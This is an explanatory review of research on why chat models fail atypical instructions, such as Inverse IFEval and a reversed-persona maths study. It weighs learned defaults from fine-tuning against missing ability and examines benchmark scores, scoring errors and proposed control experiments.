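# When language models fail unusual instructions: learned defaults from fine-tuning or missing ability

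## What does it mean to say a model could follow an instruction but does not?

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to answer a request in the way the request specifies. Current chat models follow ordinary requests well but often do worse on atypical instructions, which are clear requests for behaviour that their training examples rarely show or usually contradict. Training may have given the models a way of answering that overrides the request, or the models may lack an ability that the request needs.

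*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring scheme) made up of such requests. One prompt asks for a detailed plan for a one-week trip, with no list and no segments. Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave sensible advice in flowing prose without a list, but split it into paragraphs. Leaving out the paragraph breaks takes no knowledge beyond what the rest of the answer already showed, so it is natural to say that the model could have complied, though the meaning of "could" here is less obvious than it looks.

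### How training shapes an answer

A chat model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) point out in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* that this gives a model broad knowledge of language and facts but mainly trains it to produce plausible continuations. A model at this stage, called a base model, may well continue a question with more questions.

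Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People, or other models, write example responses to instructions, and the model learns to imitate them, so whoever writes the examples decides what an answer looks like. Zhang and colleagues, who have done this kind of annotation, report that annotators write to an idealised pattern. The annotation standards typically require bullet points or paragraphs for advice from several angles.

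Preference training uses judgements about finished responses. In a common version, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The model being trained is then rewarded for responses that the second model scores highly. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics or programming, the reward for reinforcement learning can come from an automatic checker instead of from people.

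### Four explanations

The simplest explanation of a failure is that the model lacks the ability. One prompt in the benchmark asks for an answer in exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Claude 4 Opus put four typos in the third sentence. The likelier cause seems to be trouble keeping count while writing, since a habit of correct spelling cannot explain an extra typo.

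A response that seems to break an instruction may also fit a reading that the instruction's writer did not intend. Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, received five easy questions with the remark "you can only answer 1 correctly" and answered all five correctly. Zhang and colleagues count this as ignoring the instruction, but the remark can also be read as a prediction about the model, in which case five correct answers are a perfectly good reply. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was told not to use "bullet point format" and wrote a numbered list, which is a failure if the ban covers all lists but arguably not if it covers only bullets. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, random variation in the output and mistakes in extracting the answer among the reasons why a single failed item does not establish a missing capability.

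A learned default is the response pattern a model produces when nothing in the prompt overrides it. Defaults are usually useful, but they become a problem when the prompt asks for something else and the model follows the usual pattern anyway. Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT creates the defaults behind the failures in their benchmark, and call the result "cognitive inertia".

A stage of training other than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could have installed these defaults. Much of the long-form advice in pretraining text comes in paragraphs or lists. The people who compare responses may prefer a tidy layout, and a reward for correct answers could strengthen the tendency to answer correctly even when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. So when models answer in the same pattern that annotators write in, this is only weak evidence that the pattern came from SFT. The annotators probably learned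 what a good layout looks like from the same kind of writing that is in the pretraining data.

### Overfitting in two senses

Zhang and colleagues also describe the problem as a risk of overfitting. In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data of the same kind. For example, a classifier might memorise the labels of a thousand film reviews but mislabel new ones. The standard check is to test the model on held-out data, which comes from the same source but was not used in training.

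The claim about atypical instructions is usually that a model does well on familiar instructions, even with new questions and topics, but does badly when the instruction itself changes. Farajidizaji and Raina found small models that answered most questions in a reading-comprehension test correctly but still chose the correct option when the prompt asked for an incorrect one. Testing on held-out questions with the usual instruction would not reveal this. Statisticians would call it a failure under distribution shift, which means that the test inputs differ in kind from the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe their own prompts as out-of-distribution.

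Adding more training examples of the same kind is a standard remedy for textbook overfitting. But it would do little for a model whose training prompts all ask for the true answer, because that training doesn't penalize the model for ignoring the instruction.

### What counts as an ability

A single success or failure does not show whether a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the need for reliability with an imaginary model that picks every token uniformly at random. Such a model has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including ten pieces of advice in a single paragraph, but nobody would say that it can follow an instruction to write one.

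On one definition, a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners use this definition, but they think it is too generous. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?" without adding the numbers.

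Their own definition is that a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across queries, its output succeeds at X whenever being directed at X is the best explanation of that output. They call being directed at X "trying", without claiming that a model has a will. They propose a behavioural check for trying. If a model is trying to add, then changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and changing "what is 23 + 34" to "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The evaluator discards the answers that fail the check and measures the success rate among the rest, under several prompts and settings. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show the ability. If very few answers pass the check, there is little evidence for or against it.

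This also applies, at least roughly, to the trip plan. Suppose the evaluator replaces the ban on paragraphs with a request for exactly four. If the layout stays the same whatever the prompt asks for, the model was not trying to follow the instruction, and its failure is poor evidence about ability. If the number of paragraphs changes with the request but is off by one or two, the model was trying, in the thin sense, and failed. A learned default therefore makes the model try less often, though it would still succeed if it tried. When the ability is missing, the model would not succeed even if it tried.

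Harding and Sharadin describe preference training in similar terms. They argue that it leaves most abilities in place and changes how often a model tries to use them, since suitable prompts get around the training and a little further fine-tuning undoes it. They think few-shot examples, a small number of worked input and output pairs in the prompt, get a model to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes a try more likely to succeed. This distinction is probably too sharp for unusual instructions, where reasoning might also lead a model to try a part of the request it would otherwise neglect.

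The definition has trouble with a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin themselves imagine training so effective that no prompt gets the model to try to produce hate speech. It may be that the model would still succeed if it tried, but we would want to say that training had removed the ability. They suggest amending the definition to require some action that is practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability the model gives to the texts that would carry out the action.

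For atypical instructions, a simpler rule gives mostly the same answers: a model lacks an ability when no reasonable prompt gets it to do reliably what the instruction asks. The awkward case is a model that fails under every prompt but complies after brief retraining. Under this rule, the original model lacked the ability, whereas Harding and Sharadin would take success after very little retraining as indirect evidence that the model already had it. Neither verdict is obviously right, and it is more useful to know how much retraining the model needed.

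Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a system can do because of how it is built, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A vase expert who misses a forgery because the room is badly lit is still an expert. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that evaluators of language models tend to overlook auxiliary factors that, like bad lighting, make a competent model perform worse.

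The distinction between competence and performance can be misused. Someone defending a model can blame every failure on performance, so that no result counts against its competence. This defence is credible only if its author says beforehand under which conditions the model should succeed. How hard that is depends on how capability is defined. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out two definitions. Under the first, a capability is reliable success over a stated set of inputs, which an evaluator can test directly. Under the second, a model can add if any circuit inside it performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. The second definition allows for an ability that no prompt brings out, but behaviour alone can then never show that the ability is absent.

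### What each explanation predicts

One way to test these definitions is repeated sampling, or giving a model the same prompt many times. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model gets them right. This ranges from effectively zero to above a threshold for reliable success, and in between, a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

An average success rate can hide whether a model is unable to do some tasks or does them only some of the time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example with ten tasks and four attempts at each, in which a model at first solves nine tasks every time. If the model lost capability, it could solve six tasks every time and the other four never. If it lost reliability instead, it could still solve nine tasks on some attempts, but no task on all four attempts. A model that follows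 an atypical instruction only now and then resembles the second case, and a learned default that usually overrides the instruction would produce that pattern.

The explanations lead to different expectations for other tests as well. These are tendencies, and a strong enough default could break several of them.

| Test | Missing ability | Default from SFT | Default from another stage | Different reading |
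|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fails too, even with a suitable prompt | Complies more often than the same model after SFT | Shows the same habit if pretraining caused it; if a later stage did, the habit appears only after that stage | No firm prediction |
| Larger models | Do better as the ability grows | May override the default more often, or keep it | The same; a habit from pretraining could even grow stronger | Do better if they infer the author's intention better |
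| Repeated sampling | Success stays near zero or at chance | Some samples comply | Some samples comply | Samples split between readings, or all take the unintended one |
| Rewording | No wording helps much | Emphatic or explicit wording helps in part | The same | One clarifying sentence removes most of the failure |
| Few-shot examples | Little gain, unless the examples teach the skill | Clear gain | Clear gain | Clear gain, perhaps from a single example |
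| Brief retraining | Slow gain | Fast gain that carries over to new topics | Fast gain, perhaps slower for a habit from pretraining | Fast gain for that phrasing, little elsewhere |

The row on larger models does the least to distinguish the columns, because improvement with size fits all of them. Farajidizaji and Raina also note that earlier research found tasks on which larger models do worse because memorised patterns conflict with the request. Gains from few-shot examples are ambiguous too, since an example can both weaken a default and clear up a misunderstanding. An evaluator could separate these effects by first rewording the request until it has only one reading, then adding examples.

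The columns for SFT and for other training stages differ mainly in the first row, so sampling and rewording can show that a default exists but not where it came from. To find its source, researchers need to compare the same model before and after a given training stage. Comparisons with a base model need extra care because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. If a base model responds to the request for ten pieces of advice with a list of further requests, that failure has nothing to do with paragraphs. A fair test therefore has to present the task as a text to continue.

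## Which atypical instructions do models fail, and how often?

Inverse IFEval, the benchmark behind most of the examples so far, has published scores for 22 models from 2025. OpenAI's o3-high had the best overall score in English, 75.66 out of 100, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, had the worst, 30.43. A score is roughly the percentage of prompts on which a model did what the scoring rules required, so these models failed about 24% to 70% of the prompts. Failure rates vary just as much between types of instruction, and for some types it is doubtful that failures have anything to do with a learned default.

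### How Inverse IFEval works

Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and several Chinese universities started from conventions they saw in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, such as correct answers, questions without mistakes, and code that follows best practice. They reversed each convention to get eight types of instruction. Experts wrote the first prompts by hand and kept only those that every reviewer approved. Language models then generated 20 candidate prompts for each combination of type and subject, automatic filters removed near-duplicates, and experts checked the rest for ambiguity and wrote scoring rules. The final set has 1,012 prompts across 23 subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

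Zhang and colleagues compare the prompts to the puzzles in an IQ test, which people don't meet in daily life, and do not claim that the prompts are useful in practice. They also used pilot runs to make sure that the scoring rules separate strong models from weak ones. The failure rates therefore describe this collection of prompts, and ordinary users probably see such failures much less often.

A language model scores the responses. To check this judge, human experts verified the correct scores for two responses to each prompt, and the first judge matched them 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 98% by choosing the best of several models as the judge for each type of instruction, varying whether it saw the original prompt, and giving it more detailed directions with sample cases. The 98% may be a little optimistic, because they seem to have measured it on the same responses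 they used to choose the judges. Some judges were also among the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scores the deliberately wrong answers, including its own. But judging errors of a few per cent can't explain gaps of 50 points between models. The scoring rules are a bigger worry, because a rule may allow only one of two reasonable readings of the prompt, and even a judge that applies it perfectly would then mark the other reading wrong.

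### Scores by type

The table gives one example of each type and the English scores of four models, rounded to whole numbers. Claude 4 Opus ran in thinking mode, so it wrote out reasoning before its answer. Qwen3-235B-Instruct is a large open model without such a mode. The last column is the median of all 22 models, calculated from the published scores.

| Type | Example | o3-high | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Median |
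|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 79 | 90 | 33 | 22 | 65 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68 | 47 | 72 | 22 | 44 |
| Code without Comments | Write a database export command with no comments and no text outside the code | 83 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 80 |
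| Counterfactual Answering | Name the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* according to a passage that credits H.G. Wells | 82 | 85 | 76 | 52 | 73 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Ignore several withdrawn questions about gemstones and gold, and say how many sides a triangle has | 85 | 61 | 78 | 59 | 61 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Answer in three sentences with one, two and three typos | 88 | 84 | 68 | 36 | 59 |
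| Instructional Induction | Say how far two runners with different speeds each ran if both finished a 400-metre path | 71 | 62 | 63 | 47 | 52 |
| Question Correction | Choose a factory's total output from four options, all of them wrong | 57 | 30 | 66 | 35 | 32 |
| All types | | 76 | 67 | 65 | 40 | 56 |

Each type has only about 40 to 100 prompts per language, so a score near 50 has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 points. A five-point gap within a row is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

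The labels on the formatting and code rows may be swapped. Zhang and colleagues report 198 code prompts and 82 formatting prompts. Weighted by those sizes, the eight scores of o3-high average 77.3 rather than the published 75.66. Swapping the two sizes gives exactly 75.66, and the same swap also reproduces the published scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. So the paper has mixed up either the two sizes or the two column headings. The headings seem more likely to be wrong, because the benchmark contains about 204 computer science prompts, close to the 198 reported for code. If so, the two rows above should trade names, and the median model fails only about a fifth of the formatting prompts but more than half of the code prompts.

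The overall scores also contain a smaller error. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a score of 0 for deliberately wrong answers in English. The conference version changes this to 28.7 but leaves the model's overall score at 34.42, when it should have risen to about 39.7.

### Failures that point to a default

Asking for deliberately wrong answers is probably the benchmark's clearest test of a learned default, because the task itself is easy. A model that knows the largest planet can also name a different one, and counting five wrong answers is simple. English scores fall into two groups, with 15 models at 56 or above and seven at 33 or below. Most of the low scorers answer without reasoning first, although GPT-OSS-120B is an exception.

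Some of these failures may still come from reading the instruction as a prediction, as with Doubao 1.6's five easy questions. The difference between English and Chinese scores makes this more plausible. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the reasoning version of the large Qwen model, scored 58 on this type in English but 95 in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 went from 73 to 91, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 79 to 95. A model that can give wrong answers in Chinese can surely give them in English, so a missing ability probably doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-235B-Thinking does better in Chinese overall because its developers are Chinese, but this doesn't explain Claude's gain. Perhaps the Chinese wording sounds more like an order. But GPT-OSS-120B fell from 33 in English to 14 in Chinese, so clearer wording would not have helped every model.

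Bans on lists, paragraphs and code comments also mostly test a default, because leaving something out takes little skill. The database command example is a less clean test, because it also requires every variable name to be one letter and a number. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 85 on one of these two types and 22 on the other, whichever column belongs to which type. This is evidence against treating "cognitive inertia" as a general trait that models have to different degrees. A model probably has many separate defaults, some of which are easy to override.

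At least one of the formatting failures is questionable. Zhang and colleagues fault Doubao 1.6 for splitting a trip plan into segments, but the response they print is a single paragraph. The breaks may have disappeared in typesetting, or the judge may have made a mistake.

Counterfactual Answering tests whether a model follows an instruction to answer only from a passage when the passage contradicts facts the model learned in training. A model fails, for example, if it names Arthur Conan Doyle as the author when the passage names someone else. Most models do fairly well, with a median score of 73, possibly because ordinary reading tests also often ask questions about a given passage.

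### Failures that also test a skill

Prompts that specify an exact number of typos require a model to misspell on purpose and keep count, and a model can do one but fail at the other. GPT-OSS-120B had to put a typo into each of six adjectives in a passage and leave everything else unchanged. It changed "reclusive" to "reculsive" and copied the rest without errors. Since it could misspell one adjective, it probably could have misspelled five more. The failure looks more like a return to the default of correct spelling than a missing ability, though the model may also have had trouble finding the six words. Claude 4 Opus added an extra typo, probably because it miscounted.

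Another prompt tells the model to add the letter b to the end of every word. Claude 4 Opus wrote a long account of China's Grand Canal and got most words right, but turned "unify" into "unifytb". It was clearly trying to follow the instruction, but models process text in tokens that often cover several letters, which makes edits to single letters error-prone. Zhang and colleagues file this prompt under Counterfactual Answering although it contains no false passage, so the eight types are evidently less uniform than their names suggest.

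In Mid-turn Instruction Modification, a model has to keep track of which requests still stand. The prompts are by far the longest in the benchmark, so a model could fail because it loses track of the requests, as well as from a habit of answering every question. It could also fail because a prompt is ambiguous. In one prompt, the user asks for a summary of a first text, then says not to summarise "the text" for now but to repeat the text below with three emojis. Claude 4 Opus summarised the first text and repeated the second with emojis. Under the scoring rule, the second request cancels the first, but a reader could also think it applies only to the second text.

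### Prompts with no unusual instruction

Two of the types contain no atypical instruction at all. They make up 244 of the 1,012 prompts, or about 24%.

Instructional Induction uses problems that resemble well-known exercises but have a simpler answer. In one, two runners cover a 400-metre path, so each runs 400 metres whatever their speeds. Another prompt gives a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, adds a lot of data about its motion, and asks for the weight. Claude 4 Opus used an equation with air resistance and answered 91 kilograms. A learned pattern arguably overrode the question, but the prompt doesn't require unusual behaviour, and a careless reader might make the same mistake.

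Question Correction had the lowest median score, at 32. In the factory example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day for 20 days, or 1,520 in total, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The prompt doesn't say what to do when no option fits. Zhang and colleagues want the model to point out the mistake and give the right answer. In a similar problem about a cup of water, Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out 75 grams, remarked that the problem might contain an error, and then chose 45 grams because it had to choose something. It was able to give the expected response, but it is less clear whether it disobeyed an instruction, since many people would also guess on a multiple-choice test.

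Low scores on this type may well come from training on exam questions that always have a correct option. If so, the failures are evidence of a learned default, but they concern how a model fills in an unstated expectation. Reasoning models are not generally better at this type, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 6 in English, compared with 35 for the Instruct version.

Some of the items also seem faulty. One asks which of four sentences has a typo in the underlined word, but as printed, no word is underlined. GPT-OSS-120B objected to the word "then" in one of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model knew the correct answer and picked an approximate option anyway, but the model's response does little to support this.

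### Comparison with ordinary IFEval

The benchmark takes its name from IFEval, an older test of ordinary instruction following. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), IFEval has about 540 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint on things such as format, length and capitalisation. A program can check all of these, so the test needs no judge.

Zhang and colleagues compare how 13 models rank on IFEval and Inverse IFEval. o3-high came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second on both. Doubao 1.6, with thinking, rose from 12th on IFEval to 6th on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell the most, from 5th to 13th according to the paper's figure. The paper's text says it fell to 15th, which is impossible among 13 models. That number may come from an earlier comparison, since the caption of another figure mentions 15 models.

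GPT-OSS-120B fell by five places, Kimi K2 by four, Claude 4 Opus without thinking by three, and o4-mini by two. Ranks can make small differences in score look large. GPT-OSS-120B is 9th with an average of 62.3 over the two languages, less than half a point behind the models in 7th and 8th. The fall of Qwen3-235B-Instruct reflects a larger gap in scores, as its average of 41.8 is more than 20 points below those three models.

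The comparison suggests that Inverse IFEval measures something that IFEval misses, but it doesn't isolate what, because the two tests differ in subjects, prompt lengths and scoring as well as in how usual their instructions are. Developers may also have trained their models on constraints like those in IFEval, because a program can check them and assign rewards automatically. A model trained this way would rank higher on IFEval even if atypical instructions weren't especially hard for it.

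### Scores of newer models

ByteDance's Seed team, which helped create the benchmark, has since published scores for later models. Its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8, 78.9 for GPT-5 High and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its results page for the next generation, *Seed2.0*, lists 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 78.9 for Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2 High. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

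The gains over 2025 are small. o3-high averaged about 76 over the two languages in the original paper, and the best later score is five points higher. Part of that gain may come from changes in the test setup, since GPT-5 High and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 75 and 72.5 in the original paper but 78.9 and 75.3 in the Seed1.8 card. Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.2 High scored below the smaller and older GPT-5 mini High, which got 74.8 on the same page, and Seed2.0 Pro scored slightly below Seed1.8.

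Other abilities grew much faster over the same period. Gemini's score on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, rose from 37 with version 2.5 Pro to 75 with version 3 Pro, according to ByteDance Seed, while its score on Inverse IFEval rose by about five points. We would expect roughly this pattern if many of the failures came from defaults that don't fade as models become more capable. Scores may instead be approaching a ceiling set by ambiguous or faulty prompts, though that ceiling can't be much below 90, because four of the five models in the original paper approached or passed that score when only the best of 32 responses counted. Neither of the newer reports breaks the scores down by type, so we can't tell from them whether models still fail the same instructions.

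### Playing a student who is bad at maths

A second dataset avoids some of these problems by using a paired-instruction test, which compares a model's answers to the same input under an ordinary and an altered instruction. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to answer maths questions as a middle school student. One prompt describes a strong student and the other a weak one, who makes careless errors, misreads questions and lacks confidence. The weak student's prompt also tells the model to make realistic mistakes and label them in brackets. The descriptions are this detailed because single-sentence descriptions of below-average and above-average performance had produced the same outputs.

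Each model answered, three times, the same 100 school-level word problems from a standard dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers without a persona and with each of the two student personas.

| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 |
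| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

Playing a strong student barely changed the results, so the long persona description itself probably didn't confuse the models. As the weak student, three of the seven models lost less than 5% in accuracy and the other four lost between 12 and 29 points, although Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most lost less than 5%. The smallest model made the most mistakes, while o1, a reasoning model, made no more than usual. Since o1 is probably able to get a sum wrong, missing ability is an unlikely explanation for its result.

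Accuracy alone understates how far the models complied. GPT-4o rated the contrast between the two students' reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3, and its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (a correlation of 0.77). o1 received 2.7. Its weak student reasoned in a visibly different way but still reached the correct answer. That is a fair portrayal on any single question, because a struggling student sometimes gets the right answer and the prompt never says that the final answer must be wrong. But a weak student would not get 99% of 100 questions right. o1 changed its style as asked but kept the correct answers, much as Claude 4 Opus dropped the list from its trip plan but kept the paragraphs.

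This task, like giving deliberately wrong answers in Inverse IFEval, goes against the usual aim of being correct. The models were older, from 2024, and the instruction was much longer and more explicit. Some models' accuracy still barely changed, which makes a simple misreading of the prompt less likely as the general explanation.

### The explanation offered for the failures

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on what they saw while working with annotation teams. Their experience is worth taking seriously, but they don't measure how rare unusual instructions are in any SFT dataset or test any model before and after SFT.

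They note that "fine-tuned models" such as Qwen3-235B-Instruct perform poorly, and they see this as a sign that the benchmark works as intended. But every model they tested was trained to follow instructions, including the top-ranked ones. They are really comparing models with and without a thinking mode.

Zhang and colleagues also changed their wording between versions. In the September 2025 abstract, they attribute the conflicting patterns to SFT. In the abstract of the 2026 conference paper, they attribute them to "alignment training", a broader term that usually includes preference training, although the abstract on the conference's website still says SFT. The body of the conference paper also describes SFT as the source. But in a passage on why reasoning helps, they write that the correct response departs from "standard patterns in the pre-training data", which would place the origin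 of the habit before any fine-tuning.

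## Do models that fail have the ability the instruction needs?

A learned default from any stage of training can explain a failure only if the model could have done what the prompt asked. Researchers have checked for this ability by using paired tests, which first confirm that a model can do the ordinary version of a task, and by sampling many answers to see whether any comply. On simple tasks, larger models clearly have the ability. Small models often know the ordinary answer that the instruction asks them to change, but it is harder to tell whether they could have changed it.

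### The same question with two instructions

Farajidizaji and Raina ran a paired-instruction test on five Qwen3.5 models that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The altered instruction asked for an incorrect option on four-option multiple-choice questions, the opposite of the true sentiment in sentiment classification, and twice the correct answer on arithmetic word problems. Each task had three datasets and each instruction had three wordings, and the published results are averages over the wordings.

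The models weren't given a chance to work anything out in writing. Thinking mode was off, and the arithmetic prompts asked for the final answer without an explanation. On the other two tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina took whichever permitted answer had the highest probability at the first token, so a model couldn't be marked wrong for refusing or using the wrong format.

Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR):

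IFFR = (items with the true answer under both instructions) ÷ (items with the true answer under the ordinary instruction)

Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, and repeats 60 of those 80 answers when the prompt asks for a wrong option. Its IFFR is 60/80, or 75%. The other 20 questions don't count, because a model that can't answer a question correctly can easily choose a wrong option by accident.

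A model that picked at random under the altered instruction would have an IFFR of about 25% with four options and 50% with two. A higher rate means the model still uses its knowledge to give the true answer, and a lower rate means it uses its knowledge to avoid that answer. For doubling, the chance level is close to zero because a random number would almost never match the original answer. The table gives the IFFR rounded to the nearest per cent.

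| Dataset | Chance | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 25 | 96 | 98 | 81 | 25 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 25 | 80 | 92 | 36 | 20 | 1 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 25 | 71 | 84 | 31 | 16 | 1 |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal texts) | 50 | 96 | 90 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 50 | 94 | 84 | 37 | 50 | 9 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 50 | 98 | 94 | 33 | 57 | 2 |
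| MAWPS (arithmetic) | ~0 | 61 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | ~0 | 60 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | ~0 | 61 | 22 | 20 | 5 | 18 |

On RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school students, the IFFR fell from 95.72% for the 0.8B model to 4.15% for the 27B model. The 0.8B model still answered 70% of the questions correctly under the ordinary instruction.

The decline is uneven. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2B model repeated a larger share of its correct answers than the 0.8B model, perhaps because the smallest model's answers shift more with any change in the prompt. The 9B model did worse than the 4B model on two of the sentiment datasets, where its results also varied a lot with the wording. The clearest exception is MultiArith, where the 27B model solved 97% of the problems and the 9B model solved 78%, but the 27B model had an IFFR of 18%,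 compared with 5% for the 9B model. The dataset has 180 problems, so the 27B model repeated about 31 answers and the 9B model about 7.

MultiArith problems usually take at least two calculations, and doubling the result adds another, all without written working. This might overload even the 27B model, but then it is odd that the 9B model seems to do better. Part of the reason may be that IFFR only counts repeats of the original answer. If the answer is 12 and the prompt asks for twice the answer, IFFR treats a wrong reply of 19 the same as a correct reply of 24. The arithmetic rows therefore understate the failures, probably most for the small models, and Farajidizaji and Raina don't report how often the models gave exactly twice the answer. Some of these rows also rest on few items. For example, the 2B model solved only about 11 of the MultiArith problems to begin with.

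### Knowing the answer and changing it

The sentiment results are good evidence that the smallest model, at 0.8B parameters, ignored the instruction. It named the true sentiment of the informal texts 88.1% of the time under the ordinary instruction and 89.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the opposite. By Harding and Sharadin's check, it wasn't trying to reverse its answers, because changing the request made almost no difference to them.

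The multiple-choice results also look like a learned default at first. Three of the four letters satisfy a request for a wrong option, so a model could comply 75% of the time by picking at random. The 0.8B model complied about 4% of the time on the reading questions it had answered correctly, so difficulty in writing a wrong letter can't explain its failures.

But a model may have each part of an ability without being able to combine them. Here it has to work out the right answer and turn it into a different one before it writes anything. If it manages the first step but not the second, it gives the right answer unchanged, which IFFR counts. So a rate far above chance shows that the model solved the problem, but not that it could have changed the answer as instructed.

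Language models have trouble combining steps without writing them out. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught four models invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and could combine them in writing, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance. This was true of both GPT-4o and much smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports a similar gap for operations on a single stored fact. Models could state a fact about a person, but struggled to say whether a stored number was odd or even unless they wrote out their reasoning both in training and when answering. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but don't use it.

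The comparison is loose because those models had to retrieve facts from training, whereas a film review is in the prompt and "positive" has only one opposite. Reversing a two-way label is probably about the easiest second step there is, but even an easy step can lower a small model's performance. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. Young children often fail a test because of something other than the ability being tested, such as having to remember several things or hold back a response. Hu and Frank tested the same abilities in language models with more and less demanding methods. In one riddle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is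 $1.50. Models did better on such riddles when Hu and Frank only compared the probabilities of the two answers than when the models had to write one. Across the four abilities they tested, the gap between methods was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

If changing an answer is an extra demand of this kind, we would expect it to affect small models most. The steep fall in IFFR as models get larger fits that well, but it also fits the explanation that larger models override a default more easily.

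One comparison is evidence against a simple lack of skill, at least for the 4B model. It answered 91% of the RACE-Middle questions and 92% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. When it then had to choose a different letter, its IFFR was 81% on RACE-Middle and 36% on ARC-Challenge. If it were unable to choose a different letter in one step, it should have failed about equally often on both datasets. RACE-Middle questions come with a passage, and perhaps the model is less likely to follow an instruction when a long text separates it from the answer.

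Even 36% is worse than random picking. However, it is an average over three wordings with very different results, and the published spread implies that at least one wording gave a rate below 20%. So the 4B model could use its knowledge to avoid the right answer at least some of the time, and did this much less when there was a passage to read. This looks more like a failure to apply an ability than a lack of one, though the ability seems shaky.

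Taking only the most probable answer also hides how much the instruction changed the probabilities. If the altered instruction lowers the probability of the right option from 95% to 55%, the model still chooses that option and IFFR records a failure, even though the instruction had a large effect. Farajidizaji and Raina used these probabilities to score the answers, so reporting them would show whether the small models ignored the instruction or followed it too weakly to change their answers.

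### The missing control

Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their metrics don't show why models fail. Giving the model the answer and asking only for the change would be a simple and very helpful control. For example, the prompt could state that a text's sentiment is positive and ask for the opposite, state that the correct option is B and ask for another letter, or give the number 12 and ask for its double.

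If the 0.8B model failed even then, the difficulty of solving the task and changing the label in one step would not explain the failure. The model might not know how to reverse a label, or it might tend to copy any label in the prompt. If it passed, we would know it can reverse a label, and its failure in the full test would come either from combining the steps or from a default of answering correctly.

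To separate those two, a test needs another condition with the same number of steps but no conflict with the usual answer. The prompt could ask for "blue" if a text is positive and "green" if it is negative. A model that does this reliably in one step can classify a text and convert the result to a different label. If it still labels a positive text "positive" when the prompt asks for the opposite label, a learned default is by far the most likely reason. The new labels should be single tokens that the model writes easily, or the control would add another difficulty.

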